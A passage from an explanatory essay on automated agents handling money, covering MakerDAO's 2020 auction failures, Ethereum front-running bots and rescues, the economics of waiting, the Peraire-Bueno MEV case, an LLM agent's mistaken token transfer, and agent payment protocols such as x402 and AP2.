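There is good evidence that bots made the congestion worse, but only weak evidence that they did it to win auctions. Blocknative acknowledges that much of the bot activity came earlier that day, before the failed auctions. It also says the bots may have been trying to place their transactions directly behind other people's to profit from the price changes. It did not know who owned the accounts, and it showed no connection between them and the keepers that bid zero. Three weeks after the crash, MakerDAO said it did not have enough evidence to confirm or rule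 out an attack.

Falling prices alone cause many more transactions and liquidations at the same time, so an auction that needs a quick second bid is most likely to fail when MakerDAO has the most ether to sell.

### How MakerDAO repaired itself

The failed auctions left MakerDAO about 5.4 million Dai short. Under its existing rules, holders of MKR, its voting token, decide the system's settings and in return bear its losses. When auctions recover too little, MakerDAO creates new MKR and sells it for Dai, which reduces existing holders' share of the total.

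By 29 March MakerDAO had sold 20,980 MKR for 5.3 million Dai, or about 253 Dai each, which increased the MKR supply by roughly 2%. The venture capital firm Paradigm won 68% of these sales, according to The Block's *MKR auctions conclude with crypto venture firm Paradigm emerging as the biggest winner*. The sales compensated the system for its loss without recovering any ether from the keepers, and collateral again backed nearly every Dai.

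On 13 March, token holders also voted to extend the auctions' bidding window from ten minutes to six hours, so that a delayed bid would have time to arrive. They raised the lot size from 50 to 500 ether, which meant fewer auctions for the same amount of collateral. Four days later they agreed to accept USDC, a stablecoin run by a company, as collateral, which let keepers create Dai quickly when they ran short.

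A keeper's Dai stays locked in its bid until somebody outbids it or the auction ends, so with the longer window, keepers could run out of Dai even sooner in a crash. In August 2020, MakerDAO therefore capped the total debt in auctions at 20 million Dai.

By August 2021 MakerDAO had replaced the format with Dutch auctions, in which the price starts high and falls until a keeper accepts it. That keeper buys immediately, so no Dai is locked up in bids. A keeper can also buy without its own money by taking out a flash loan, which it borrows and repays within a single transaction. It uses the loan to buy the ether, then sells the ether and repays the lender.

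In the old auctions, the last bid won if nobody outbid it, even if it was zero. In the new Dutch auctions, the price keeps falling until someone buys, which could end just as badly if every keeper's transaction were stuck. To prevent this, an auction has to restart once it has run for a maximum time or the price has dropped by a maximum percentage, according to Consensys, an Ethereum software company. If the limit were 40%, an auction that opened at $120 would stop at $72. No keeper could get the ether for nothing, but it would remain unsold, and MakerDAO would carry the risk of a further fall in the market.

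### What the borrowers received

MakerDAO's rules didn't promise anything to borrowers whose ether had sold too cheaply, so holders of its MKR token had to decide whether to compensate them. MakerDAO's *Vault Compensation Poll* (2020), held in April, set out both sides. Supporters of compensation pointed out that the system had performed badly and that MKR existed to insure against this kind of failure. They also worried that MakerDAO's reputation would suffer if MKR holders took the rewards of growth and left the risks to users. Opponents replied that the code was public and that borrowers had accepted the risk by using it. They feared that paying once would create an expectation of paying again, and argued that borrowers could have run their own keepers to bid for their ether.

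That last argument is hard to take seriously, because in auction 1866 a working keeper with enough Dai couldn't get a bid through. The worry about precedent is stronger, because borrowers who expect a refund have less reason to keep a safe amount of collateral. But it applies more to losses from falling prices than to losses from a broken auction, since a careful borrower could do little to prevent the latter once liquidation had begun.

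In April, 65% of the votes were in favour of compensation, as CryptoSlate reported in *DeFi posterchild MakerDAO reflects on $4 Million “Black Thursday” ETH losses*. A working group then drew up a plan, and MakerDAO's *Vault Compensation Plan Approval Poll* (2020) put it to a vote in September. Voters could choose how much of the collateral's value a borrower should end up with, from 0% to 24.67%. The top figure is what a perfect auction leaves, because (150 − 113) ÷ 150 is 24.67%. MakerDAO would pay in MKR, at one token per 250 Dai:

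compensation in MKR = (chosen percentage − percentage already received) × debt × 1.5 ÷ 250

The borrower in the worked example would have received 5.9 MKR at the highest setting, which replaces the missing $1,480.

This time 65% of the votes were against paying anything. Only 38 holders took part, with a total of about 88,000 MKR, and CoinDesk noted that large holders dominated the vote. The voters had an obvious conflict of interest, since the plan would have paid borrowers in MKR and diluted the voters' own tokens. MakerDAO's rules had required holders to accept dilution when it sold new MKR in March, but in September they could refuse it.

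Johnson's lawsuit, which sought more than $28 million, took much longer. He claimed the Maker Foundation and related companies had misrepresented the risks, partly by telling borrowers that a liquidation would cost them a 13% penalty. According to CoinDesk's *$28M MakerDAO 'Black Thursday' Lawsuit Moves to Arbitration* (2020), 13% was not a hard cap in MakerDAO's white paper, but Johnson said various Maker products gave it as the maximum. In September 2020 the case went to arbitration under the Foundation's terms of service.

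The case later returned to court, and in February 2023 the judge dismissed every claim, according to *Maker Defendants Win Dismissal of ‘Black Thursday’ Class Action* (2023), an announcement by Skadden, which defended the companies. The judge did so because Johnson hadn't described the alleged misrepresentations in enough detail, according to Law360's *Johnson v. Maker Ecosystem Growth Holdings, Inc. et al*. The judge let him try again, and the two sides reached a deal in mediation that April, Blockworks' *Maker firm settles for $1.16M with users liquidated in Covid crash* reports. One company agreed to pay $1.16 million without admitting wrongdoing. The judge approved the settlement on 9 February 2024, nearly four years after the crash, according to Bloomberg Law's *$1.16 Million Crypto Platform Class Settlement Approved by Judge* (2024).

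The keepers that had bid zero paid none of that money. Before legal fees, it is 14% of the $8.3 million, or nearly half of the estimated $2.5 million that the auctions' failure cost borrowers. The second comparison seems fairer, since borrowers had kept their Dai.

### Whether the new auctions are safer

Kjäer followed the auctions until November 2020. From 14 to 16 March, only 62% reached the second phase. After that, all 356 auctions did, including those held while the price of ether fell more than 30% in early September.

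This is encouraging but not much of a test. From the end of August, keepers never had to handle more than about 392,000 Dai of debt at once, while in March MakerDAO had liquidated 18 million Dai in two days. Part of the improvement also came from borrowers rescuing more of their debt before it was liquidated. They rescued 54% of the debt facing liquidation on 12 and 13 March and 89% over the following eight months, probably because more of them managed their vaults with software. Other borrowers seem to have learned from the March borrowers' losses.

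*Liquidation Mechanisms and Price Impacts in DeFi* (Tian and Zhu, 2025), a Bank of Canada working paper, compares MakerDAO's auctions with the simpler method of Aave, another lending system. Aave lets a liquidator buy the collateral at a fixed discount to the market price. Tian and Zhu wanted to know which method pushes the market price down further, because each forced sale can trigger more liquidations.

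In their model, auctions have two opposite effects. Competition raises the price of the collateral, so the lender has to sell less of it to recover each loan. But auctions also offer higher expected profits, which attract more liquidators, who liquidate more of the eligible loans. If taking part is cheap, there are plenty of liquidators under either method, and auctions do less damage because they sell less ether per loan. If taking part is expensive, the second effect outweighs the first, and auctions make the fall worse. In between, the result depends on the initial shock, and auctions do worse after large ones.

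Data from Ethereum fit the cheap case. Within the same block, the price of ether dropped by an average of 0.01% around a MakerDAO liquidation and 0.054% around one on Aave. MakerDAO sold at an average discount of 1.8%, compared with 5% on Aave. Once Tian and Zhu accounted for the discount, the choice of liquidation method no longer made a significant difference to the price drop.

These averages are less informative about a crash. In the model, liquidators can borrow whatever they need through flash loans, which removes the shortage of Dai that stopped one keeper in March 2020 but not the competition for space on the blockchain. Fees rise when prices fall, so a crash can move the auctions from the cheap case towards the expensive one just as the number of liquidations peaks.

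Selling the ether at a fixed discount would have prevented sales at zero, but it doesn't let borrowers benefit from competition among liquidators. Liquidators can't offer a better price, so they compete by paying part of the discount as tips to whoever decides the order of transactions. The borrower loses the full discount however many liquidators want the ether.

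## Racing bots on Ethereum and the value of waiting

In March 2020, some of MakerDAO's keepers lost auctions because their bids got stuck in the mempool. A transaction can also fail because other programs read it there. In August 2020, two researchers tried to rescue about $12,000 for a stranger on Ethereum, but a bot copied their transaction and took the money first. The bot could do this without AI by following a rule for copying other people's transactions.

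### How a rescue gave the money away

The stranger used Uniswap, an exchange that runs on smart contracts. People who deposit coins there for others to trade against receive tokens, which they can later exchange for their deposit. The stranger had sent some of these tokens to the exchange's own contract by mistake and asked in a support channel whether they could be recovered. Late that night, Robinson realised that anyone could recover them (Robinson and Konstantopoulos, 2020, *Ethereum is a Dark Forest*). The contract's "burn" function cashed in whatever tokens the contract held and sent the proceeds to any address the caller chose.

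Nobody had taken the money in the eight hours or so it had been there. Robinson was more worried that a bot would front-run his own attempt to take it. Front-running means using advance knowledge of someone's order to get another order in ahead of it. Most front-running bots look for specific kinds of transaction, such as a large purchase that will push up a price. But Phil Daian, who had analysed the DAO theft, had told Robinson about "generalized frontrunners", which can copy any pending transaction without their owners knowing anything about the contract. These bots replace the sender's address with their own and run the copy privately to see whether it makes money. If it does, they send it with a higher fee so that it goes first.

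The rescuers tried to disguise the call. They wrote one contract that would call "burn" only after a second contract had unlocked it, and they planned to send the unlocking and the withdrawal in the same block. The withdrawal would fail if a bot tested it by itself. Infura, the service they used to send transactions, rejected it for the same reason. After several attempts, they let the withdrawal go into a later block than the unlocking. By then the contract was unlocked, so a bot could run the withdrawal, find the call to "burn" inside it and copy only that. According to Paradigm, the venture capital firm where both researchers worked, someone took the money within seconds of the withdrawal entering the mempool.

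A sender on Ethereum can cancel a pending transaction by replacing it with a harmless one at a higher fee, but a bot that has read the original can still use it to find the money. Cancelling the rescue would only have stopped the rescuers from competing for it. *Frontrunner Jones and the Raiders of the Dark Forest*, by Torres, Camino and State, describes attackers who monitor the queue of pending transactions continuously, so a sender should assume that any profitable transaction has been read as soon as it is public.

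The mistake had been visible on the blockchain all along, but it took some insight to see that it was worth $12,000. A simple program could copy the rescue transaction without having that insight.

### The rescue that avoided the public queue

Eighteen days after Robinson and Konstantopoulos published their account, a larger rescue succeeded, partly because the rescuers had read it. In *Escaping the Dark Forest*, a security researcher known as samczsun describes finding a contract that held over 25,000 ether, worth more than $9.6 million. The contract belonged to Lien Finance, a project with anonymous developers. Anyone could create the contract's tokens for free and exchange them for all of the ether.

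Both obvious responses were dangerous. If samczsun withdrew the ether in a public transaction, a bot could copy it. If Lien warned its users to withdraw, that would also alert attackers. The earlier post had recommended contacting Scott Bigelow, a researcher who was working on better ways to disguise transactions, or asking a miner to put the transaction directly into a block. Bigelow had tested his method with only $200 and didn't want to rely on it for $9.6 million, so the group looked for a miner.

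The rescuers approached SparkPool, a group of miners that pooled their computing power. Its developers had an unfinished feature for accepting transactions privately and completed it in two hours. The rescuers simulated their four transactions repeatedly and sent a dummy transaction through the new channel to check that it stayed out of the mempool. They then sent the real ones and waited about 15 blocks, because SparkPool produced only some of Ethereum's blocks and used only part of its capacity for the private channel. The transactions gave Lien's team enough tokens to withdraw the ether themselves.

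The operation took about seven hours on 15 September 2020, according to samczsun. During that time, anybody who read the contract carefully could have emptied it. The rescuers accepted this risk because the flaw was hard to notice, whereas a public transaction would have exposed it.

A private channel still requires trust. SparkPool's staff could have read the transactions and taken the money, so the rescuers first checked everyone's identity and got permission from Lien's team. Sending the transactions privately meant that only a few identifiable people with reputations to lose could read them, rather than every bot watching the public queue.

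### What waiting is worth

Samczsun's group had to weigh the benefit of preparing carefully against the risk that somebody else would act first. In the 1970s, economists had studied a simpler version of this problem, with no rival. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) is about developing wilderness before anyone knows what the land is worth untouched. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) is about building a ring road through the public forests around Paris. Waiting to build leaves both options open, whereas building rules out preserving the forest later. Waiting therefore has extra value for a decision-maker who expects to learn something in the meantime, even one who doesn't mind risk.

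Suppose a purchasing agent can take a deal that gains 100 with probability 0.8 and loses 300 otherwise. It can also pay 5 to wait and find out whether the deal would gain or lose.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now, with no way to undo | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 | 20 |
| Wait and check | 0.8 × 100 − 5 | 75 |
| Act now, with the option to undo for 10 | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 10 | 78 |

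If the deal is irreversible, checking saves an average of 60, because the agent avoids a loss of 300 one time in five. If the agent can undo the deal for 10, checking saves an average of only 2, which is less than the check costs, so the agent does better to act first and undo the bad deals afterwards. Checking first is better only when undoing a deal costs more than 25. This assumes that the agent discovers a bad deal before the undo window closes.

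An agent that asks only whether the deal is worth taking will wrongly accept it, because the average gain is 20. Mason and Weeds call this a now-or-never decision and point out that it ignores the possibility of delay. Henry proved that replacing uncertain results with their averages leads people to make irreversible choices too often. In the example, an agent that treats the deal as a certain gain of 20 will value waiting at only 15, because it sees nothing to learn.

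The argument is clearest for all-or-nothing choices like this one. When the decision-maker can also choose how much to commit, uncertainty doesn't always favour committing less. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* establishes that it does so more widely than economists had recognised, but not for people who are very reluctant to accept less in one period in return for more in another.

Waiting can also be irreversible. If a thief had emptied Lien's contract while the rescuers were preparing, the rescuers could not have undone the delay.

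### When a rival may get there first

Now suppose a rival takes the deal during the check with probability *q*. The agent still pays for the check but often finds that the deal has gone, so waiting is worth

80 × (1 − *q*) − 5

The value of checking first falls below 20, the value of acting now, once *q* exceeds about 0.69. The agent then does better to take the irreversible deal without checking, although it will still lose 300 one time in five. Competition can therefore remove the reason to check first without reducing the loss from a mistake.

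The time a check takes matters as much as its cost. *Strategic investment under uncertainty* describes models in which rivals arrive at random and each arrival may take away the opportunity. If a rival arrives on average after 10 seconds, *q* reaches 0.69 after about 11.6 seconds, so a check is worth doing if it takes 11 seconds but not if it takes 12. For the Lien rescuers, *q* was probably low for hours while they kept quiet and would have jumped close to 1 if they had sent a public transaction, so they had to finish checking before they sent anything.

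Treating *q* as fixed leaves out the rivals' reasons for acting when they do, and they may face the same choice. Suppose several identical agents see the deal at once. An agent that acts immediately beats any that check first, and agents that choose the same speed have equal chances of getting the deal. The table shows what each agent can expect.

| Number of agents | Everyone checks | One acts now, the others check | Everyone acts now |
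|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 each | 20 for the one that acts | 10 each |
| 3 | 21.7 each | 20 for the one that acts | 6.7 each |
| 4 | 15 each | 20 for the one that acts | 5 each |

With two or three agents, each does best to check as long as it expects the others to check. With four, each does better by acting immediately, whatever the others do. All four therefore rush and expect 5 each, when they could expect 15 each if they all checked. Making each agent better at calculating its own interest would not help, because rushing is already its best choice.

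Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, found a similar division in a model of two firms choosing when to adopt a new technology. If going first brings little advantage, both can wait until the time that suits them best. If the advantage is larger, each tries to act just before the other, until adoption is so early that the leader earns no more than the follower. Economists later added uncertain demand to such models and found that competition can remove most of the value of waiting, so that firms invest when the expected profit is barely above zero.

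Going second is sometimes better. In *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages*, Dai, Jiang and Wang (2023) gave the second firm lower costs and found that both firms delayed significantly, each hoping to go second. Going second can also be better when agents learn from each other's mistakes, as in the earlier example where one of ten agents went first and the others watched. Waiting doesn't help when there is only one deal and the first agent takes it, as with the $12,000 on Uniswap.

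The formula for *q* leaves out another danger of speed, which is that a fast rival may already know which deals are good. Suppose 80 of 100 deals are good, and a better-informed rival takes half of the good ones before the purchasing agent sees any. The agent is left with 40 good deals and 20 bad ones, and if it accepts them without checking, it loses 33 per deal on average. The presence of fast rivals could then be a reason to decline unchecked deals. An agent that only measures how quickly deals disappear would speed up instead.

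### When cooperation cannot be withdrawn

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes discourage bad behaviour by threatening to stop cooperating. This is harder if they can't take back the cooperation they have already given. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, studied two players who each choose a level of cooperation every round and can never reduce it. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff and raises the other's.

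One of their examples uses this payoff:

payoff in a round = other player's level − ½ × (own level)²

The players' combined payoff is highest if both choose level 1, which gives each of them 0.5 a round. But one player could stay at level 0 while the other goes to level 1. The totals below add up all future rounds, with each round counting for 80% as much as the one before.

| | If the partner can withdraw | If the partner cannot withdraw |
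|---|---|---|
| Cooperate fully from the start | 0.5 every round, total 2.5 | 0.5 every round, total 2.5 |
| Stay at 0 while the partner cooperates | 1 once, then 0, total 1 | 1 every round, total 5 |

If the partner can retaliate by going back to 0, a player gains nothing by cheating, and both can cooperate fully from the first round. If the partner can't go back, a player doubles its total by cheating, because the partner has already given everything and has nothing left to withhold.

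Lockwood and Thomas show that the players can still cooperate if they do it gradually and each makes its next increase conditional on the other's. With these numbers, the best path that neither player wants to abandon starts at 0.4, rises to 0.5 and then about 0.56, and approaches 0.8 without reaching it. It stops short of 1 because each player keeps the other cooperating by threatening to withhold further increases, and beyond 0.8 those increases are worth too little for the threat to work. Near 0.8, a small further step by both would bring each player a net gain of only 0.2 per unit, while a player that skipped its own part would save 0.8 per unit.

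Irreversibility also helps in one respect, since a player can't take back what it has already contributed. The loss gets smaller as the players care more about the future. But the basic difficulty can arise even when actions aren't strictly irreversible. Lockwood and Thomas give the example of two sides that disarm. They could rebuild complex weapons, but this may be so difficult that the threat to do so is weak.

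Two companies' agents would face the same problem if they exchanged confidential designs for a joint product. An agent that sends everything at once can't punish the other for sending nothing back. The agents could exchange the designs in parts, each holding back its next part until the other has delivered. The most valuable part should probably not come last, because the agent that receives it then has no reason to reciprocate.

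None of this works between strangers who deal with each other only once. The bot that took the $12,000 had no future dealings with the rescuers at stake, so only an outsider could have penalized it.

### Bait for the trading bots

In April 2023, two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, took about $25 million from the owners of bots that made "sandwich" trades, and American prosecutors later brought a case against them. Such a bot sees that a customer is about to buy a token, buys some first, lets the customer's purchase push up the price and then sells. The profit comes at the customer's expense and depends on the three trades happening in that order.

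The bots relied on a private route to keep others from interfering with that order. Most Ethereum validators use MEV-Boost, software that lets them leave transaction ordering to specialist block builders. ("MEV" stands for maximal extractable value, the profit available from choosing the order.) A relay between the builder and the validator shows the validator only a header, a summary of the block. It is supposed to reveal the transactions only after the validator has signed the header, so that the validator can't read the trades first and rearrange them.

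*The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains how the brothers got around this. They placed eight transactions as bait, and the bots prepared sandwich trades around them. The brothers' validator then returned a signed header with two important fields set to zero. The relay revealed the block's contents without checking those fields, and the brothers substituted their own transactions. In one example that prosecutors showed at trial, a bot paid $2.3 million in a dollar stablecoin for tokens worth $8.25 and could no longer make the sale that was supposed to follow.

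That is about 280,000 times what the tokens were worth, compared with 250 times in the Quoine case. No exchange operator could cancel the trade. Instead, the prosecutors indicted the brothers in May 2024 for wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money. DL News called the case the first criminal prosecution to centre on MEV.

The two sides disagreed about whether anybody had been deceived. Prosecutors described a "bait and switch" in which the brothers posed as honest validators, while the defence compared the scheme to "stealing a base in baseball", according to Unchained. ForkLog reported that prosecutor Danielle Marie Kudla conceded in closing that there was no specific law on blockchain fraud, but argued that the ordinary rule against lying for gain applied on Ethereum too. The lawyers also disagreed about intent. Prosecutors maintained that the brothers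 could be guilty even if they hadn't known their actions were illegal.

Jurors repeatedly asked for definitions of terms such as "unlawful" and "intentional". After a three-week trial and three days of deliberation, they could not agree, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict*, 2025). Within days, prosecutors asked for a new trial as soon as February 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *MIT Crypto Brothers Should Face New Trial Next Year, US Says*, 2025).

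Clarke instead acquitted both brothers of all charges on 16 November 2026. Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that could influence the recipient's decision. Clarke found that the false fields "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", because the relay never checked them. She also described Ethereum as an adversarial environment "with no terms of use", and noted that the brothers had not traded on a regulated market with rules against such conduct (The Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*).

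This reasoning follows from the definition of fraud, but it means the case against the brothers would have been stronger if the relay had checked the two fields and they had fooled it with plausible values. When a program checks nothing, an exploit is easier to carry out and harder to prosecute as fraud. Companies that run relays or agents could publish the conditions under which their software will act and make the software check them. A false answer would then be more likely to count as a material lie, and the checks would often stop the exploit.

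The bots could do little to protect themselves once they saw the bait. A bot that paused to investigate why someone was offering such an easy profit would probably have lost the trade to another bot, as the agent in the example does when *q* is high. The bots' owners could still have limited how much a bot might spend on the first half of a sandwich, which would not have slowed the bot down.

The acquittal doesn't make such exploits legal. Clarke wrote that she was not deciding whether the brothers' conduct was right, or whether it broke laws they had not been charged with breaking. But she ordered the case closed, and there will be no retrial. A fraud conviction would normally have brought an order to repay the victims. Without one, the bots' owners will recover nothing through this prosecution.

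## AI agents that hold money, and the payment systems they use

Lobstar Wilde, an AI agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet, ran on a language model, unlike the programs that lost money in the earlier cases, which all followed fixed rules. On 22 February 2026 it tried to give a stranger about $300 worth of a token and instead sent its whole holding of 52 million tokens, with a market value of up to $450,000. Its owner, Nik Pash, at first suspected an attack but found that the agent had made the mistake by itself.

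### How the agent gave away its tokens

Pash built the agent with OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, published under the name pashpashpash, he describes giving the agent $50,000, a Twitter account and access to trading services. Strangers soon created a cryptocurrency in the agent's name, arranged for its wallet to receive the trading fees and gave it 5% of all the tokens. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to someone who was begging in its replies.

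The agent then crashed because its conversation history contained a tool name of more than 200 characters, and the model's provider rejected every request that included that name. OpenClaw normally prompts the agent to save important facts to files, then summarises a long conversation to shorten it. Both steps need a working call to the model, so neither could run. Pash had to start a new session, which kept the files but lost the conversation.

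He told the agent to read its old messages and catch up. It recovered the habit of giving tokens to beggars, but not the fact that it already owned millions of tokens, because it had never written that to a file. A stranger then asked for 4 SOL (the currency of the Solana blockchain), worth about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus infection. The agent bought about $300 worth of tokens and checked its balance only afterwards. It saw 52 million tokens, treated them all as the new purchase, and sent them to the stranger.

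At the prices in Pash's account, $300 would have bought only about 35,000 tokens, so the agent sent roughly 1,500 times too many. If it had also checked its balance before the purchase, it could have worked out how many tokens it had bought.

Much of the press blamed a decimal error. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the loss to the agent misreading the stranger's request. Pash's explanation is more convincing, because he could examine the agent's records and because it explains why the agent sent exactly its whole balance. A check for misplaced decimal points would not have stopped this payment, since the agent sent the number of tokens it meant to send but was wrong about where they had come from.

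### What the mistake cost

Reports valued the tokens at $250,000 to $450,000, but the recipient reportedly got only about $40,000 for them. The higher figures come from multiplying the number of tokens by a recent price, which assumes that all of them could be sold at that price. Anyone who quickly sells 5% of a token's supply will use up the best offers and push the price down. The $40,000 is therefore a better measure of what the recipient gained. The agent might have earned more by selling slowly, so its loss is harder to estimate.

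The wallet recovered anyway because the agent's post about its mistake increased trading in the token, which generated fees. According to Pash, the token's total market value passed its earlier level within an hour, and by the end of the day the wallet held over $300,000. None of this reversed the original transfer. People who traded the token after hearing about the mistake had unintentionally compensated for the loss, and a purchasing agent that overpays a supplier can't rely on similar compensation.

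Pash could act on the lesson because he still had money and an agent to improve. He had been running an old version of OpenClaw, and the developers had apparently already fixed the error that caused the crash. But OpenClaw still had no way to save the information an agent had before this kind of crash.

### If the recipient had been an agent

The recipient was a person who had asked for about $320 and could easily see that something had gone wrong. English and American law generally require someone who receives money by mistake to return it, but a recipient who spent it in good faith before learning of the mistake may have a defence.

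An agent in the recipient's place could have sold the tokens and spent the proceeds within seconds. As in the Quoine case, a court would then have had trouble finding a human who knew of the mistake at the time. Fast spending can therefore make recovery harder, both legally and in practice.

A receiving agent is also well placed to catch the mistake, because it has a record of what it asked for. Its owner could instruct it to hold any payment over twice the requested amount until a human reviews it. That rule would have kept the 52 million tokens unspent, with almost no burden on the recipient. But an owner profits from an agent that spends a windfall quickly, so few owners would adopt this rule unless a contract or the law required it.

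### One mistaken payment, three payment systems

Suppose a household's AI agent pays a plumber's $300 bill, then misreads a reminder and pays it again. The plumber's agent immediately spends both payments on parts. Whether the household can recover the second $300 depends heavily on how its agent paid.

When the household pays by card, its bank first authorises the payment, which reserves the money, and the plumber's payment company later captures it. Until the capture, the plumber can cancel the payment and no money moves. Afterwards, the plumber can issue a refund. If the plumber refuses, the household can dispute the charge with its bank, which may take the money back through the card network (a chargeback). The plumber can contest this, but a double charge for one job is a fairly clear case.

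The chargeback works even though the plumber's agent has already spent the money on parts. The plumber's payment company has to return $300 to the household and then collect it from the plumber, so the parts supplier doesn't have to give anything back. Card networks handle an irreversible purchase by arranging compensation in advance.

They don't cover every mistake. If the agent had booked a second visit by accident and the plumber had done the work, the household would have little to dispute. The grounds for disputing an agent's purchase also differ between credit and debit cards, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). In April 2026, American Express launched the first purchase protection from a card network specifically for agents, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*.

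An instant bank transfer, such as one over FedNow, protects the household much less because it is final within seconds. The household's bank can ask for the money back, but the plumber has to agree. An honest plumber would return it, but might need to wait until the next customer had paid.

The third system, x402, is a standard that lets a program pay for a web request. The household's agent requests something from a server, which replies with the code 402 ("Payment Required") and a price. The agent repeats the request with a signed permission to move that amount of a stablecoin. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the permission and sends the transfer to a blockchain. According to *A402* (2026), the seller delivers only after the blockchain has confirmed the payment. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, points out that no human approves the payment and that the process includes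 no step for holding or reviewing it.

Circle's *What is x402?* describes x402 as a way of negotiating payments, not a payment system, so developers could in principle use it with a reversible payment method. But Hodge found that 99.6% of the money moved as USDC, a dollar stablecoin that Circle issues. In x402's basic "exact" scheme, nobody can reverse a payment after it executes, and any refund is a new payment that the seller must choose to make (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*). Circle can freeze USDC at a particular address, usually in response to a legal order, but freezing the plumber's coins would not return them to the household.

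| | Card | Instant bank transfer | x402, "exact" scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the payment completes | After capture, often days later | Within seconds | When the blockchain confirms it |
| Can the household recover the $300 if the plumber refuses? | Often, through a chargeback | Usually only through a court | Usually only through a court |
| What if the plumber's agent has spent it? | The payment company still owes the $300 | The household has a claim against the plumber | The same, if the household can identify the plumber |

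The last condition is hard to meet. The x402 website advertises that users need no account and give no personal information. A household would know its plumber, but an agent that buys data from an unfamiliar server may have only a wallet address with which to pursue a complaint.

The same website lists chargebacks among the faults of older payment systems. Leaving them out makes sense for a weather report that costs a tenth of a cent, because handling one dispute would cost more than thousands of sales bring in. Mohammadkhani and colleagues argue that the design fails for flights, repairs and other large purchases that people often cancel. They work for a company that is building an alternative, but the point holds regardless. Some developers are adding escrow. Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* proposes deferring payment, which could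 leave time to notice an error before any money moves.

### What AP2 records

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses how to prove what the user wanted. Mohammadkhani and colleagues describe its three signed records, called mandates. The intent mandate records the user's goal and spending limit, the cart mandate records what the agent selected, and the payment mandate records the charge.

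In the plumber example, the household might have asked its agent to pay for repairs up to $1,000 a month. The mandates would show one bill and two charges for it, which the household could give its bank as strong evidence of a mistake if the agent had paid by card. If the agent had paid over x402, the household would have the same evidence but still depend on the plumber to send $300 back. AP2 doesn't move money on a blockchain or give anyone the power to reverse a transfer. The two standards can work together, and Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) mentions a demonstration in which an agent used AP2 to find a product and x402 to pay for it.

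The spending limit in an intent mandate can prevent some mistakes. If Lobstar Wilde's wallet had enforced a limit of $320 per gift, it would have refused to send tokens with a market value of $450,000. But a limit can't stop a wrong payment that falls within it. Someone can also reuse an old mandate for a new payment unless the software ties each mandate to the situation that produced it, according to a finding cited by Mohammadkhani and colleagues.

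Mandates also don't show why an agent acted as it did. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) advises companies to record the information the agent relied on, any warning signs it encountered, and why it did or didn't ask for confirmation. Pash could trace his agent's mistake only because he had such records.

### How much agents are spending

The x402 website has reported 75.4 million transactions over 30 days between about 94,000 buyers and 22,000 sellers. The payments totaled $24.2 million, an average of 32 cents each. These figures measure use of the protocol, which is very different from how much AI agents buy.

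In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined every x402 payment they could identify on Base, a blockchain that the exchange Coinbase built. They counted 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million over the 280 days to 23 June, and traced where buyers' money came from and where sellers sent it. In 21% of the payments, a wallet paid itself or the money provably moved in a closed loop. Another 64% were between wallets in a linked group, which might mean that someone was inflating the count or that a company was moving money between its own accounts.

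At most $20.3 million of the total could have been independent trade, and only about $188,000 can be shown to have reached a service in the main public catalogue. Facilitators pay the blockchain fees, so anyone can produce millions of payments almost for free. Ling and colleagues estimate that making the same number of payments would cost about $356,000 in fees.

The website's total is hard to compare with this research because it is undated. Ling and colleagues found about 186 million payments on Base and Solana over 280 days, so the website's 30-day total would equal 40% of that. Participants at the Clifford Chance roundtable heard in June 2026 that x402 volumes had fallen considerably.

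Later counts don't change this conclusion much. In October, *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported that Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, had counted over 138 million agent payments on Base. A month earlier, Hodge had estimated that only 0.6% to 7.5% of the x402 trade that looked genuine came from agents, or $150,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025. This estimate may be too low, because the method treats an agent that keeps paying one fixed price as an ordinary script. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) found that two repeating loops accounted for 83% of the small automated payments it attributed to agents. Most of the $2.6 billion in the title came from a service that moves money between blockchains.

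Irreversible payments are tolerable when they are this small, since nobody needs a chargeback for 32 cents. But an agent can repeat a small mistake very quickly. Bitquery describes a wallet on Base that bought something about three times a second for 52 days, at roughly 0.7 cents each time. Nothing indicates that this was an error, but a faulty agent buying at the same rate would lose about $1,800 a day, and no single payment would be large enough to exceed a per-payment limit or trigger a review. A daily limit on total spending would catch the problem.

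### Authorised but unwanted

Legal protection for consumers depends largely on whether they authorised a payment. If a thief uses the household's stolen card details, the payment is plainly unauthorised. The plumber's second $300 is less clear, because the household gave its agent permission to pay for repairs and the agent stayed within the monthly limit, even though nobody wanted the result. Wagman (2026) distinguishes "authorization to spend" from "authorization to judge" in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*

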